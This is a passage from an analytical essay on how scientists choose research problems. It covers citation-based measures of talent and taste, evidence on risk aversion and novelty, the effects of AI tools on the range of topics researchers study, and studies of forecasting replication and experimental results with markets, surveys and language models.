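Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the variation can be divided between the two factors. Among the physicists studied, log *Q* had a variance of 0.21 and log *p* a variance of 0.93. Stable differences between scientists therefore account for about 18% of the variation in log citations, and "luck" for the other 82%. Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019), in *Success and luck in creative careers*, call luck's share the randomness index. This share depends on who is in the sample. If all the scientists were equally able, luck would account for all the variation, however much ability affected citations.

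A share of 18% means *Q* correlates with the log citations of a single paper at about 0.43. By the earlier conversion from correlation to pairwise accuracy, someone who knew every physicist's *Q* could pick the more cited of two papers about 64% of the time without reading either. Any test that asks people or AI systems to predict citations and shows them the authors' names could therefore reward knowledge of reputations.

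Measuring *Q* well takes a long career. Among scientists with *n* papers each, *Q* accounts for a share of 0.21/(0.21 + 0.93/*n*) of the variation in average log citations. That share is 53% with five papers and reaches 80% only at about 18. Each of those papers also needs ten years to collect its citations.

### Where good choices go in the model

Sinatra and colleagues assume that scientists pick projects at random, each with some potential *p*, and then improve on them by a personal factor *Q*. They estimated that *p* and *Q* were uncorrelated and concluded that all scientists draw potential from the same distribution. If so, no scientist is consistently better than others at choosing problems.

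Citations cannot separate skill at choosing problems from skill at execution. A physicist who always finds projects with twice the usual potential and carries them out with average skill will get twice the usual citations per paper. So will a colleague who takes ordinary projects and doubles their impact through excellent experiments, and the model will give both the same high *Q*. *Q* therefore includes any lasting advantage in choosing problems, together with skill at execution. An occasional inspired choice is counted in *p*, where it looks like luck. The data are consistent with problem selection accounting for all of *Q* or none of it, so the 18% is not an estimate of how much problem selection matters.

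### Hot streaks

*Q* is also less constant than the model requires. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) examined the careers of 20,040 scientists, as well as artists and film directors. A scientist's two most cited papers were 1.57 times as likely to appear back to back as they would be by chance, and a fixed *Q* can't produce such clusters.

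Liu and colleagues proposed that a scientist's typical impact rises to a higher level for a while and then falls back. When they fitted this model to the data, 90% of scientists had at least one of these hot streaks, typically lasting about 3.7 years. A streak could begin at any point in a scientist's sequence of papers, which explains why the single best paper seems to appear at a random point in it. Scientists did not publish more during a streak, so higher output does not explain the higher impact.

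One possible cause of a hot streak is a good choice of problem that leads to several strong papers. *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (2021) offers some support for this. Scientists tended to explore a range of topics before a streak and concentrate on fewer once it began. Streaks were associated with exploration followed by concentration, but not with either alone. The scientists may have been trying out problems until they found a fruitful one, but a lucky success could also have brought them money and attention, which they used to do more of the same.

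About two-thirds of the scientists who had a hot streak had only one. If streaks come from well-chosen problems, most of these scientists chose that well only once, which is hard to reconcile with a strong, lasting ability to choose good problems.

### A measure of taste

Koltun and Hafner (2021), in *A Measure of Research Taste*, tried to measure good judgement with a single number. They defined taste as a researcher's consistency in producing high-impact work, and measured impact by citations. This definition describes results, whereas research taste usually means a set of judgements that may or may not lead to such results.

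Their measure, CAP, takes its name from citations, authors and publications. For a given year, it uses the papers a researcher published in a five-year period ending two years earlier. If *P* is the number of those papers, and paper *i* has *C*ᵢ citations and *A*ᵢ authors, then

CAP = Σ [*C*ᵢ − *A*ᵢ − *P* ≥ 0].

The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so CAP counts the papers with at least *A*ᵢ + *P* citations. If a researcher has ten papers, each by four authors, a paper needs 14 citations to count. With a hundred such papers, it would need 104. Every additional paper raises the threshold for the others, so publishing weak work can lower the score.

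The better-known h-index has no such penalty. It is the largest number *h* such that a researcher has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. Koltun and Hafner compared the two measures among the 100 researchers with the highest CAP in each of four fields. The correlation with the number of papers was 0.87 for the h-index and 0.24 for CAP. This suggests that CAP is not just a count of papers, although selecting researchers for their high CAP may have affected the comparison.

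Like other citation measures, CAP favours popular subjects. The ten highest-ranked computer scientists in 2020 all worked on computer vision. Koltun and Hafner attribute this partly to the popularity of AI research and partly to uneven coverage in the database they used, and they accept that fashion affects citations. A researcher can therefore score well by joining a crowded field at the right time, which may not show good judgement about science.

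CAP also rewards scientists who recognise a poor project early and drop it, since an abandoned project adds nothing to *P*. But it equally rewards scientists who complete a sound experiment and don't publish the negative result, which leaves other laboratories to repeat the experiment.

### Reputation, collaborators and abandoned projects

Sinatra has warned against treating *Q* as a measure of how good a scientist is. In Northeastern University's *New study*, she says it measures how the scientific community perceives someone's output, and may reflect their institution, location and even gender. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026) notes that the mathematics would be the same if *Q* came entirely from such advantages. It also cites experiments with artificial cultural markets, in which social influence made success a poor guide to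 quality.

*Success in creative careers depends little on product quality* (Simkin, 2020) makes a stronger criticism. It calculates a correlation of only 0.19 between *Q* and winning a Nobel Prize, and suggests that *Q* reflects marketing ability more than the quality of the work. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (Simkin, 2021) shows that a model in which scientists copy citations at random can produce some careers full of highly cited papers without any differences in talent.

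The low correlation is weaker evidence against *Q* than it looks. Of the 25 Nobel laureates among the 2,887 scientists, five were in the top 25 by *Q*. The correlation between winning the prize and being in that top 25 is only 0.19, but five is more than 20 times the 0.2 or so laureates expected there by chance. *The correlation coefficient between citation metrics and winning a Nobel or Abel Prize* (2021), also by Simkin, instead treats laureates as the top of a hidden ranking by the prize committee. If that ranking and log *Q* are normally distributed, an overlap of five implies a correlation of roughly 0.6. *Q* seems to be related to what prize committees value, though reputation may influence them too.

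Citation counts miss some kinds of achievement. Simkin points out that Andrew Wiles, who spent years proving Fermat's Last Theorem, is not among the 100,000 most cited scientists. Yet few people would say Wiles chose his problem badly.

Collaboration makes it still harder to identify good choosers. A doctoral student whose supervisor picked the topic gets a share of the citations, and so does a co-author who joined after the difficult decisions. Sinatra and colleagues found that the random-impact rule held whether they divided credit evenly or unevenly among co-authors, but no division of credit can show who chose the problem.

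Publication records also leave out abandoned projects. Suppose a physicist starts 20 projects, whose potential varies as much as *p* does in Sinatra and colleagues' model. After a few weeks, the physicist identifies the five most promising and finishes and publishes only those. Each of the five papers will typically attract about 3.2 times as many citations as a paper by an equally skilled colleague who finishes everything. The physicist's *Q* will appear to be about two and a half standard deviations higher, even though both chose their initial projects at random. Knowing when to stop is a valuable part of research taste, but it is a different ability from problem selection, and the two can't be told apart from the published papers alone.

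Foster and colleagues suggest adding research proposals to the data. Proposals describe what scientists wanted to study before they knew the results, including some projects that later failed. The data would still leave out ideas that scientists rejected before writing anything down.

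## Do scientists avoid risky problems, and does the record teach AI to do the same?

Foster and colleagues found that scientists mostly return to chemical links they already know, and Rzhetsky and colleagues calculated that scientists would have uncovered the same knowledge sooner by making bolder choices. The evidence that scientists avoid risk, and that this harms science, is much better for some meanings of "risk" than for others. If scientists do avoid risk, an AI system that learns to choose problems from the published record may learn to do the same.

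### Three meanings of risk

A project can be risky because it will probably fail, because its payoff could vary widely, or because it departs from existing work. These often occur together, but not always. A tenth attempt to crystallise a difficult protein will probably fail, even though neither the method nor the goal is new. A survey of insects in an unstudied forest is new but will almost certainly find something worth publishing.

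A project can also be more likely to fail than another and still have a narrower spread of payoffs. A project with a 90% chance of producing nothing and a 10% chance of a result worth 1 usually fails, but its payoff has a standard deviation of only 0.3. The standard deviation is 10 for a project that always produces a result, equally likely to be worth 1 or 21.

Published papers are most informative about novelty, because their references and keywords show how far they depart from earlier work. They are a poor guide to the other two, since failed projects are rarely published.

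### Novel papers and their citations

Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, measured a paper's novelty by which journals it cites together. Using 17.9 million papers, they counted how often each pair of journals appeared in the same reference list. They then shuffled the citations, keeping the number each paper made and received the same, to see how often each pair would appear by chance. In 1980, papers cited the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* alongside *Experientia* far more often than expected by chance, but alongside *Life Sciences* far less often.

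Uzzi and colleagues gave each paper two scores. Its median pair showed how conventional its references were overall, and its 10th-percentile pair showed whether they included some atypical combinations, meaning pairs rarer than expected by chance. The researchers then counted how many papers became hits, which they defined as the top 5% by citations over eight years.

| References overall | Hit rate without atypical pairs | Hit rate with atypical pairs |
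|---|---|---|
| Less conventional than the median paper | 2.05% | 5.33% |
| More conventional than the median paper | 5.82% | 9.11% |

The most successful papers combined very conventional references with a few unusual pairs. Further analyses covering 243 fields and several decades found the same pattern. Yet only about 41% of papers from the 1990s had unusual pairs by this measure. Teams of three or more included such pairs more often than scientists working alone.

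The other 59% did not necessarily make a mistake, since unusual projects may fail more often before they reach a journal. Reference lists also reflect how scientists present an idea, which may differ from how they arrived at it. Uzzi and colleagues point out that Newton presented his laws of gravitation using accepted geometry, although his new calculus had helped him find them. Other scientists may also cite familiar work to help a radical idea gain acceptance.

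*Bias against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2016) measured the novelty of 1,056,936 articles published in 2001 by whether they cited pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, with more weight given to pairs of distant journals. It then tracked the articles' citations for years afterwards. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to end up in the top 1% by citations, but their citations also varied more.

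Novel papers were slow to gain recognition and less likely to rank among the most cited over a short period. They attracted more citations from other fields but not from their own, and they tended to appear in journals with a lower Impact Factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles. A committee that judged them after three years, or by their journals, would therefore have underrated many of the best.

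### How reviewers and funders respond

Reviewers see proposals before anyone knows the results, so their scores are a more direct judgement of problem choice. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Kevin Boudreau and colleagues ran a grant competition at a leading research university and randomly assigned reviewers to proposals, producing 2,130 evaluations. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. They also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, perhaps because they could see more of the flaws.

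Reviewers were assigned at random, so novel proposals did not simply go to harsher ones. But Boudreau and colleagues could not randomise novelty, so the novel proposals may have been weaker in other ways. Scores alone are also not enough to judge whether the reviewers were wrong, which would require knowing how all the projects turned out, including those without funding.

Funders can encourage scientists to take risks by penalizing failure less. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American charity, funds scientists rather than specific projects, gives them great freedom and tolerates early failure. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, typically funds defined projects and is less forgiving when grants come up for renewal. *Incentives and Creativity*, a 2011 paper by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, compared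 73 HHMI investigators with 393 scientists who had won early-career prizes and relied mostly on NIH grants. The paper weighted the comparison group so that its earlier record resembled the HHMI investigators' record.

Azoulay and colleagues estimated that HHMI appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by about 39% and the number in the top 1% by citations by about 96%. It also led to about 35% more flops, which are papers cited less, after adjusting for age, than the scientist's least-cited work before appointment. Flops rose roughly in line with total output, so the share of papers that flopped hardly changed, while the share in the top 1% rose by about 40%. The investigators' results improved rather than became more variable, so the increase in both hits and flops does not by itself show that they made riskier choices.

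Freedom to fail may have caused the improvement, but HHMI may also have chosen people who were about to do their best work. Matching scientists on their past records cannot rule this out, because a selection committee may notice promise that publications don't show. Talent alone is a weaker explanation for why HHMI investigators also moved towards new lines of research after their appointments. But an appointment brings money and prestige as well as tolerance of failure, and any of these could help a scientist change direction.

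### Why fair rewards can still discourage risk

Scientists might avoid risk even if reviewers judged every discovery perfectly. *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2024) explains why with a model in which the scientific community can see what scientists discover but not how hard they worked or how risky their projects were. When a project produces nothing, the community can't tell whether the scientist took a sensible gamble and lost or did very little work. If it rewarded failure as much as success, scientists would have no material reason to work hard. It therefore has to reward success more, which penalises scientists whose bold projects fail.

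In Gross and Bergstrom's main example, a scientist chooses a level of effort, *e*, and a level of risk, *x*, both between 0 and 1. The project yields a publishable result with probability *e*(1 − *x*), so even with full effort it fails with probability *x*. Riskier projects have more valuable results when they succeed, worth *x* on average. The average output is therefore

*e* × *x* × (1 − *x*).

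This is highest, at 0.25, when scientists work as hard as they can and half of their projects fail. But scientists also care about their livelihoods. Their satisfaction rises with the square root of their reward, so they prefer a certain reward to a gamble on a larger one with the same average. Effort lowers their satisfaction by up to 0.1.

The table compares four ways of paying scientists. Gross and Bergstrom worked out the two marked with an asterisk, and the figures for the other two follow from their assumptions, including that the values of published results are exponentially distributed.

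| Reward | Risk chosen | Average output | Scientist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the value of the result | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Equal to the square of the value | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| The scheme scientists would choose for themselves* | Below 0.50 | 0.20 | Above 0.24 |
| The same wage for everyone who works fully and takes the best risk, if both were visible* | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

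Scientists take too little risk when their reward equals the value of the discovery, choosing projects that fail only a third of the time. Making the reward proportional to the square of the value corrects this, because a result twice as valuable then brings four times the reward. But it concentrates rewards on a few lucky people and leaves scientists worse off on average. Scientists largely set their own standards for jobs and prestige, so Gross and Bergstrom expect them to settle for a more even distribution of rewards. In the example, output is then about 19% below what is possible, because scientists take less risk and work less hard.

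The conflict depends on effort being hidden. If the community could see how hard scientists worked, it could pay the same wage to everyone who put in the required effort. Scientists would then have no reason to avoid the most productive level of risk, even if the community couldn't see how much risk they took.

Gross and Bergstrom prove their result only for the case where effort affects the chance of publication but not the value of the published work. For the more realistic case, they rely on a second example that supports the same conclusion. They also assume that all scientists are alike and that each attempts a single project. In practice, scientists can combine safe projects with risky ones and can often salvage something useful from a failure, so the loss may be smaller.

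The model also shows why some caution is efficient. A scientist who put full effort into projects with a 90% chance of failure would produce 0.09 on average, less than the 0.16 produced by one who accepted a 20% chance. When nobody can accurately estimate an unfamiliar project's value, the winner's curse is another reason to discount its apparent promise. Gross and Bergstrom suggest that funders who ask for risky proposals but also require a record of past results may have found a reasonable compromise. Caution has a downside for science, but it also protects scientists from losing their livelihoods through bad luck.

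### What AI could learn from the record

In principle, an AI system could take worthwhile risks more often than a human scientist, because it has no livelihood to protect and its developers can log every experiment it runs. With those logs, they can distinguish a bold project that failed from one on which the system did little work. This removes the main reason for penalising failure in Gross and Bergstrom's model.

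Training on the scientific record could remove this advantage. Suppose a safe project always gets 10 citations, while a bold one has a 10% chance of getting 200 and otherwise gets none. The bold project averages 20 citations, so a system trained to maximise average citations would choose it. But a system trained to maximise the chance of at least five citations, or of acceptance by a journal that favours clear results, would choose the safe project. A system trained on citations in the first three years would also choose the safe project if researchers took longer than that to notice the bold one's success.

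Pairwise accuracy again does not reveal the problem. A judge that always picks the safe project will be right 90% of the time about which project earns more citations, but its picks will average half as many citations as the bold project would. Such a test can therefore reward the caution that a laboratory looking for rare breakthroughs would want to avoid.

An AI system that learned only from published work could also make the opposite error and conclude that unusual ideas succeed more often than they do, because the failures are missing. More papers of the same kind would not correct either error. That would require data on long-run outcomes and failed projects.

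A system can reproduce scientists' habits even if nobody trains it to predict citations. The essay *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* argues that scientists copy the methods and styles that have already got past reviewers, so successful papers become a genre. Its example is the survey experiment in political science, which makes it easy to tell a convincing causal story even when the result matters little. Language models reproduce genres very well, so they could make such papers much faster to produce. The essay also argues, without testing the claim, that language models are poor at producing useful novelty or recognising it in their training data, and that using them as scientists do now will concentrate research on already popular questions.

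Early evidence suggests that funding may encourage researchers to use AI for less distinctive projects. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) cites evidence that NIH proposals written with AI assistance were more likely to be funded but tended to be less distinct from earlier research. If that pattern continues, researchers will have a reason to keep using AI in this way, and future AI systems may learn from the resulting projects.

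### Do scientists who use AI study a narrower range of topics?

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, looked for such effects in 41.3 million papers from biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology, published between 1980 and 2025. They trained a language model to identify papers that used AI, based on their titles and abstracts, and checked its decisions against human experts' judgements. The model found 310,957 such papers, 0.75% of the total.

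Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations, and began leading research projects 1.37 years earlier. More capable or better-funded scientists may have been quicker to adopt AI, but the advantage in papers and citations remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers.

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used another language model to turn each title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects are close together. They took batches of papers and measured the distance from each batch's centre to its farthest paper. The median distance was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. A single outlier can change this measure considerably, but AI papers were also more concentrated on a second measure, which reflects how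 evenly papers spread across the space. The narrowing appeared in over 70% of more than 200 subfields.

Two papers that cited the same earlier work were also 22% less likely to cite one another if that work had used AI. Hao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that many people are working separately on the same popular problems. They found that AI papers clustered where data were plentiful, and that a topic's original impact and its priority for funders explained almost none of this clustering. James Evans, one of the researchers, described the result to New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) as a "narrowing of science around what it is that these tools can do".

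In terms of Alon's diagram, AI makes some problems more feasible, and scientists move towards them whether or not they are the most interesting. This could still be sensible for science as well as for careers if those problems are also valuable. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that overlapping work can help scientists replicate results and find practical solutions.

The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers. It does not mean that science as a whole became 4.63% narrower, and AI papers are too small a share of the total to show that. Shared vocabulary may also explain part of the gap. Hao and colleagues identified AI papers from their titles and abstracts and measured their range from the same text, so papers that mention neural networks may appear more alike even when their scientific subjects are just as varied. Comparing them with papers that share some other method, such as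 electron microscopy, would help test this. The papers that cited a given AI paper covered a slightly wider range of subjects than those citing other work, which suggests that some AI research is useful in many fields.

*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about concentration. It analysed 227 million works from all areas of scholarship, using a language model to separate those that used AI as a method from those that only mentioned it. Works that used AI clustered in fewer topics and received more citations. They were also more likely to be retracted, except in computer science and some other physical sciences. Both studies used OpenAlex, an open database of publications, so they may share its faults, but they classified the papers differently.

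Ding and colleagues found that AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely than others to rank in the top tenth for creativity, which they measured by combining novelty with citations. This is compatible with the narrowing, because a geologist who applies a standard AI method to an old question will cite an unusual mixture of geology and computer science, so the paper will look novel even if hundreds of other geologists are doing the same. Ding and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since papers that used AI as a ready-made tool scored well on new combinations but less well on introducing new terms, where papers that adapted AI to a particular problem did better.

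The best evidence that AI can broaden research comes from AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional structures of proteins. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) used its 2021 release as a natural experiment. Scientists had experimentally determined structures for fewer than 7% of the proteins in the database they studied. Researchers learned much more from the predictions about proteins without experimental structures, so Hill and Stein compared how research on the two groups changed. Basic research on proteins without experimental structures rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on those that already had them.

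This design gives better evidence of cause and effect than comparing scientists who choose to use AI with those who don't. But it concerns one tool in one field, and Hill and Stein found no similar shift in early-stage drug research, although their data there were noisy. The result agrees with Hao and colleagues' explanation that scientists use AI where data are plentiful, since scientists began to study neglected proteins after AlphaFold2 supplied data on them.

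Theory does not settle which effect will dominate. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes two models by the economist Joshua Gans, in which AI fills gaps between things scientists already know. Whether this encourages exploration or incremental work depends on how large a gap the AI can fill, and the effect can reverse as AI improves. Most of the papers in Hao and colleagues' study predate today's language models, and their most common methods included long-established statistical techniques such as principal component analysis. The scientists still chose their own problems, so the narrowing is evidence about how people choose problems when they have AI tools, and only indirect evidence about what an AI system would choose.

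## How well can experts predict which research will replicate or matter?

We can test people's judgment of research problems more directly by asking them for forecasts before anyone knows the outcome, and then scoring the forecasts, than by studying publication records. From publication records alone, we cannot separate a good choice of problem from good execution or a good reputation.

Researchers have tested forecasts of whether a published finding is true, what a new experiment will show, and whether a piece of work will matter. They usually judge truth by whether the finding replicates, or appears again when someone repeats the study with new data, and they usually use citations as a proxy for whether work matters. Choosing research problems depends most on predicting what will matter, because a finding can be true but trivial, and an experiment with an easily predicted result may not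 be worth running.

### How a replication market works

In a replication market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount if a study replicates and nothing otherwise. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 70 cents, the traders as a group treat replication as roughly 70% likely.

Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, gave each trader 100 tokens. In the simpler of their two designs, each contract paid one token and trading opened at a price of 0.50. Traders dealt with an automated market maker, a program that always offers a price and raises it as people buy. If traders have bought a net total of *s* contracts, the price is

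*p* = exp(*s*/100) / (1 + exp(*s*/100)).

Suppose a psychologist thinks a study has a 70% chance of replicating and spends 20 tokens betting that it will. The price rises to 0.59 during the purchase, so the tokens buy about 36.7 contracts at an average of 0.55 each. The psychologist gains 16.7 tokens if the study replicates and loses 20 if it does not, for an expected profit of 5.7. A second trader who puts the chance at 40% can then spend 39 tokens on about 77 contracts that pay out if the replication fails, which lowers the price to 0.40.

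Camerer and colleagues paid traders 50 cents for each token they won and nothing for tokens they never invested, so traders had a reason to bet where the price differed most from their own estimate. A survey usually gives every answer the same weight, regardless of how much the respondent knows.

### Markets, surveys and 103 findings

Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, ran the first large test, using prediction markets on 44 psychology studies that other researchers were about to repeat. If a final price above 50% counts as a forecast of success, the markets were right about 29 of the 41 replications finished in time (71%). The average answer in a survey of the traders was right 58% of the time. Giving more weight to traders who rated themselves as experts reduced this to 50%.

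Camerer, Dreber and colleagues repeated the exercise for 18 economics experiments in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* (2016), and for 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* in a 2018 project. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) then pooled the results of all three projects with those of a fourth, Many Labs 2.

| Project | Findings | Replicated | Average market price | Markets right | Surveys right |
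|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 40 | 38% | 56% | 70% | 58% |
| Economics | 18 | 61% | 75% | 61% | 61% |
| Many Labs 2 (psychology) | 24 | 46% | 64% | 75% | 67% |
| *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 62% | 63% | 86% | 86% |
| All | 103 | 49% | 63% | 73% | 66% |

The gap between 73% and 66% could easily be due to chance. But the market prices were closer to the outcome (counted as 0 or 100), missing by 38 percentage points on average compared with 42 for the surveys, a statistically significant difference. Market prices were also further from 50% than the survey forecasts, which helped because the prices were usually on the right side of 50%.

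Accuracy varied widely between projects. In economics, both methods correctly predicted the results of 11 of 18 replications, no better than predicting that every study would replicate. Some of this variation is probably luck, because each project included so few studies.

Forecasters were too optimistic overall, expecting about 60% of findings to replicate when 49% did. Their predictions of failure were more reliable than their predictions of success. Of the 31 findings that the markets predicted would fail, only three replicated, but 25 of the other 72 failed. Gordon and colleagues note that some of these failures may be false negatives, because the replications in the first two projects were too small to detect every small effect.

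*Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) reported results similar to those of earlier tests, using well-known experiments in social psychology and decision-making. Market prices implied that 70% would replicate, and 57% did. Prices correlated with the outcomes at 0.43 and survey answers at 0.26, though the survey correlation could be due to chance.

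### How much of this is reading the statistics?

The Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018) suggests that forecasters might be considering how plausible a finding is and how strong the original evidence was. The usual measure of strength is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. Camerer and colleagues gave their traders the p-value and sample size of every original study.

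Much of the forecasters' success could have come from the original findings' p-values. In Gordon and colleagues' data, about 74% of findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of the rest. These figures imply that predicting replication only for the first group would have correctly classified 75 of the 103 findings, as many as the markets did.

In *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, Vu and Faridani (2026) used the test statistics in each field's published studies to estimate how large true effects tend to be in that field, allowing for journals' preference for significant results. From this they calculated each finding's chance of replicating. An economics experiment with a p-value of 0.05, for example, has only about a 25% chance of producing another significant result in a replication of the same size.

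They compared these calculations with market prices using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the study replicates and 0.64 if it does not, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. On 70 studies with both kinds of forecast, the statistical model scored 0.216 and the markets 0.220. The model did better in economics and the markets did better on the *Nature* and *Science* experiments, where traders seem to have known something not in the test statistics.

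Other evidence also suggests that much of the accuracy in predicting replication comes from the original studies' statistics. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, people without a psychology PhD predicted the outcomes for 27 findings with 59% accuracy, and with 67% accuracy when told how strong the original evidence was. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* describes a market whose opening prices were based on the original p-values. Those prices classified 76% of the findings correctly, compared with 69% for the final prices after several days of trading.

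A researcher choosing a new problem has no p-value to consult and needs to know how likely a hypothesis is to be true before anyone has tested it. Dreber and colleagues estimated this probability by working backwards from market prices. Suppose 100 of 1,000 hypotheses are true, and studies detect 60% of the true effects but also report positive results for 5% of the false hypotheses. The studies will produce 60 true findings and 45 false ones. If replications then confirm 90% of the true findings and 2.5% of the false ones, just over half of the findings will replicate. A market price of just over 50% can therefore imply that a hypothesis had only a 10% chance of being true before it was first tested.

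Using each study's own statistics, Dreber and colleagues estimated that the psychology hypotheses had a median 9% probability of being true before the original studies. The median rose to 56% after the original result, then rose to 98% if the replication succeeded or fell to 6% if it failed. The 9% figure may be low partly because top journals favor surprising results.

### The SCORE programme and automated forecasts

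The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded a much larger project called SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), whose replication results appeared in April 2026. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) reports replication attempts for 274 claims from 164 papers, in which 55% of the claims replicated. Counted by paper, 49% replicated, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

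Two teams collected human forecasts of replicability for about 3,000 papers. Replication Markets used surveys and markets, while repliCATS had small groups discuss each claim before combining their estimates mathematically. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) checked both sets of forecasts against 37 replications. The markets classified 73% correctly and the discussion groups 68%.

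Both methods had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76, meaning a 76% chance that forecasters gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen finding that replicated than to a randomly chosen one that failed. This equals pairwise accuracy when every pair contains one success and one failure. The classification results match those from earlier projects, but with only 37 replications, a score of 73% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

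SCORE's automated forecasts were much worse. In *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability*, Rajtmajer and colleagues (2026) tested three systems, including a prediction market whose traders were software bots. None could distinguish findings that replicated from those that did not. The teams had designed the systems to predict experts' assessments, so the systems might have learned the experts' errors as well as their insights.

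Later systems have improved on this. In 2025 the Center for Open Science started a public contest in which teams could use any automated method, including language models. Teams received hundreds of past replication outcomes to learn from, and details of new claims, usually including a p-value. The outcomes of the first-round replications were not yet public, which protected that round from contamination (Center for Open Science, *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, 2025).

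| Round | Claims scored | Teams that beat a constant 50% forecast | Replication rate, most trusted fifth of claims | Replication rate, least trusted fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 points higher than the least trusted | – |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 61% | 29% |

*Predicting Replicability Challenge: Rounds 1 and 2* reports that the median team's AUC rose from 0.53 in the first round to 0.66 in the second. Teams received the first round's outcomes before the second began, and both rounds used SCORE replications. The best systems matched or beat earlier attempts to predict whether the same claims would replicate, depending on which claims were compared.

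The third round used a different project, on health behaviour, where fewer findings replicated. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* shows that the systems could still tell stronger claims from weaker ones, but many of their most confident forecasts were wrong. The systems may have learned the replication rate of the earlier claims and wrongly applied it to this project. The Center's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* had set a target of models that consistently scored below 0.20.

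Another approach is to have a language model play the participants in an experiment and see whether the original effect appears. Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, tried this on 14 studies, nine of which had replicated. The best model achieved an F1 score of 77%, a measure that combines the share of cases a system finds with how often the cases it picks are correct. But if replicable studies are the cases to find, calling all 14 replicable would score 78%, and a test this small cannot show much skill in any event.

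### Forecasting new experiments

Replication forecasters know what the original study found. DellaVigna and Pope (2018) gave forecasters a harder task in *Predicting Experimental Results*. Nearly 10,000 online workers scored points by alternately pressing two keys for ten minutes, under 18 different arrangements including various rates of pay, gifts to charity and appeals to social norms. The researchers gave 208 academics the results of three arrangements and asked them to forecast the average score in each of the other 15.

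The average of the academics' forecasts correlated with the results at 0.77 and was more accurate than 96% of the individual academics. Citations, seniority and field did not predict who would forecast well. As a group, academics made smaller errors than students or online workers, but the non-experts ranked the arrangements from least to most effective about as well. Ranking is closer to what problem selection requires, so the most eminent researcher is not necessarily the best judge.

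Averaging works because part of each person's error is their own and tends to cancel out, while the part that everyone shares remains. If the two parts are independent, the typical error of an average of *n* people is roughly

√(shared² + individual²/*n*).

A typical academic was off by about 169 points, and the average of all 208 by about 95. That implies a shared error of about 95 and an individual error of about 140. An average of five academics would therefore be off by about 114 points, most of the way to the full group's result. Adding hundreds more people would not reduce the error below 95, because they would all share that error. Averaging may also work for language models, since *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites evidence that their combined forecasts can approach the accuracy of human crowds.

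Forecasts of new experiments sometimes fail. In *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, Viganola, Buckles and colleagues (2021) used surveys and prediction markets to collect researchers' forecasts about 22 hypotheses in an online game designed to test competing theories of innovation. Neither method predicted the results well. Only 39 people traded in the markets, and 22 outcomes are too few to rule out bad luck. The task may also have been harder than the one DellaVigna and Pope set, where forecasters had three results to guide them and judged a simple, familiar activity. Here they had to work out how the theories would apply to an unfamiliar game, which is closer to what forecasting most frontier research involves.

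Language models have also predicted the results of 276 field experiments from leading economics research, with a reported accuracy of 78% (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025, *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*). Experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas were particularly difficult to predict. Because the experiments came from well-known published work, the models may have seen the results in training, which could have inflated the overall accuracy.

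### Do grant scores predict influential research?

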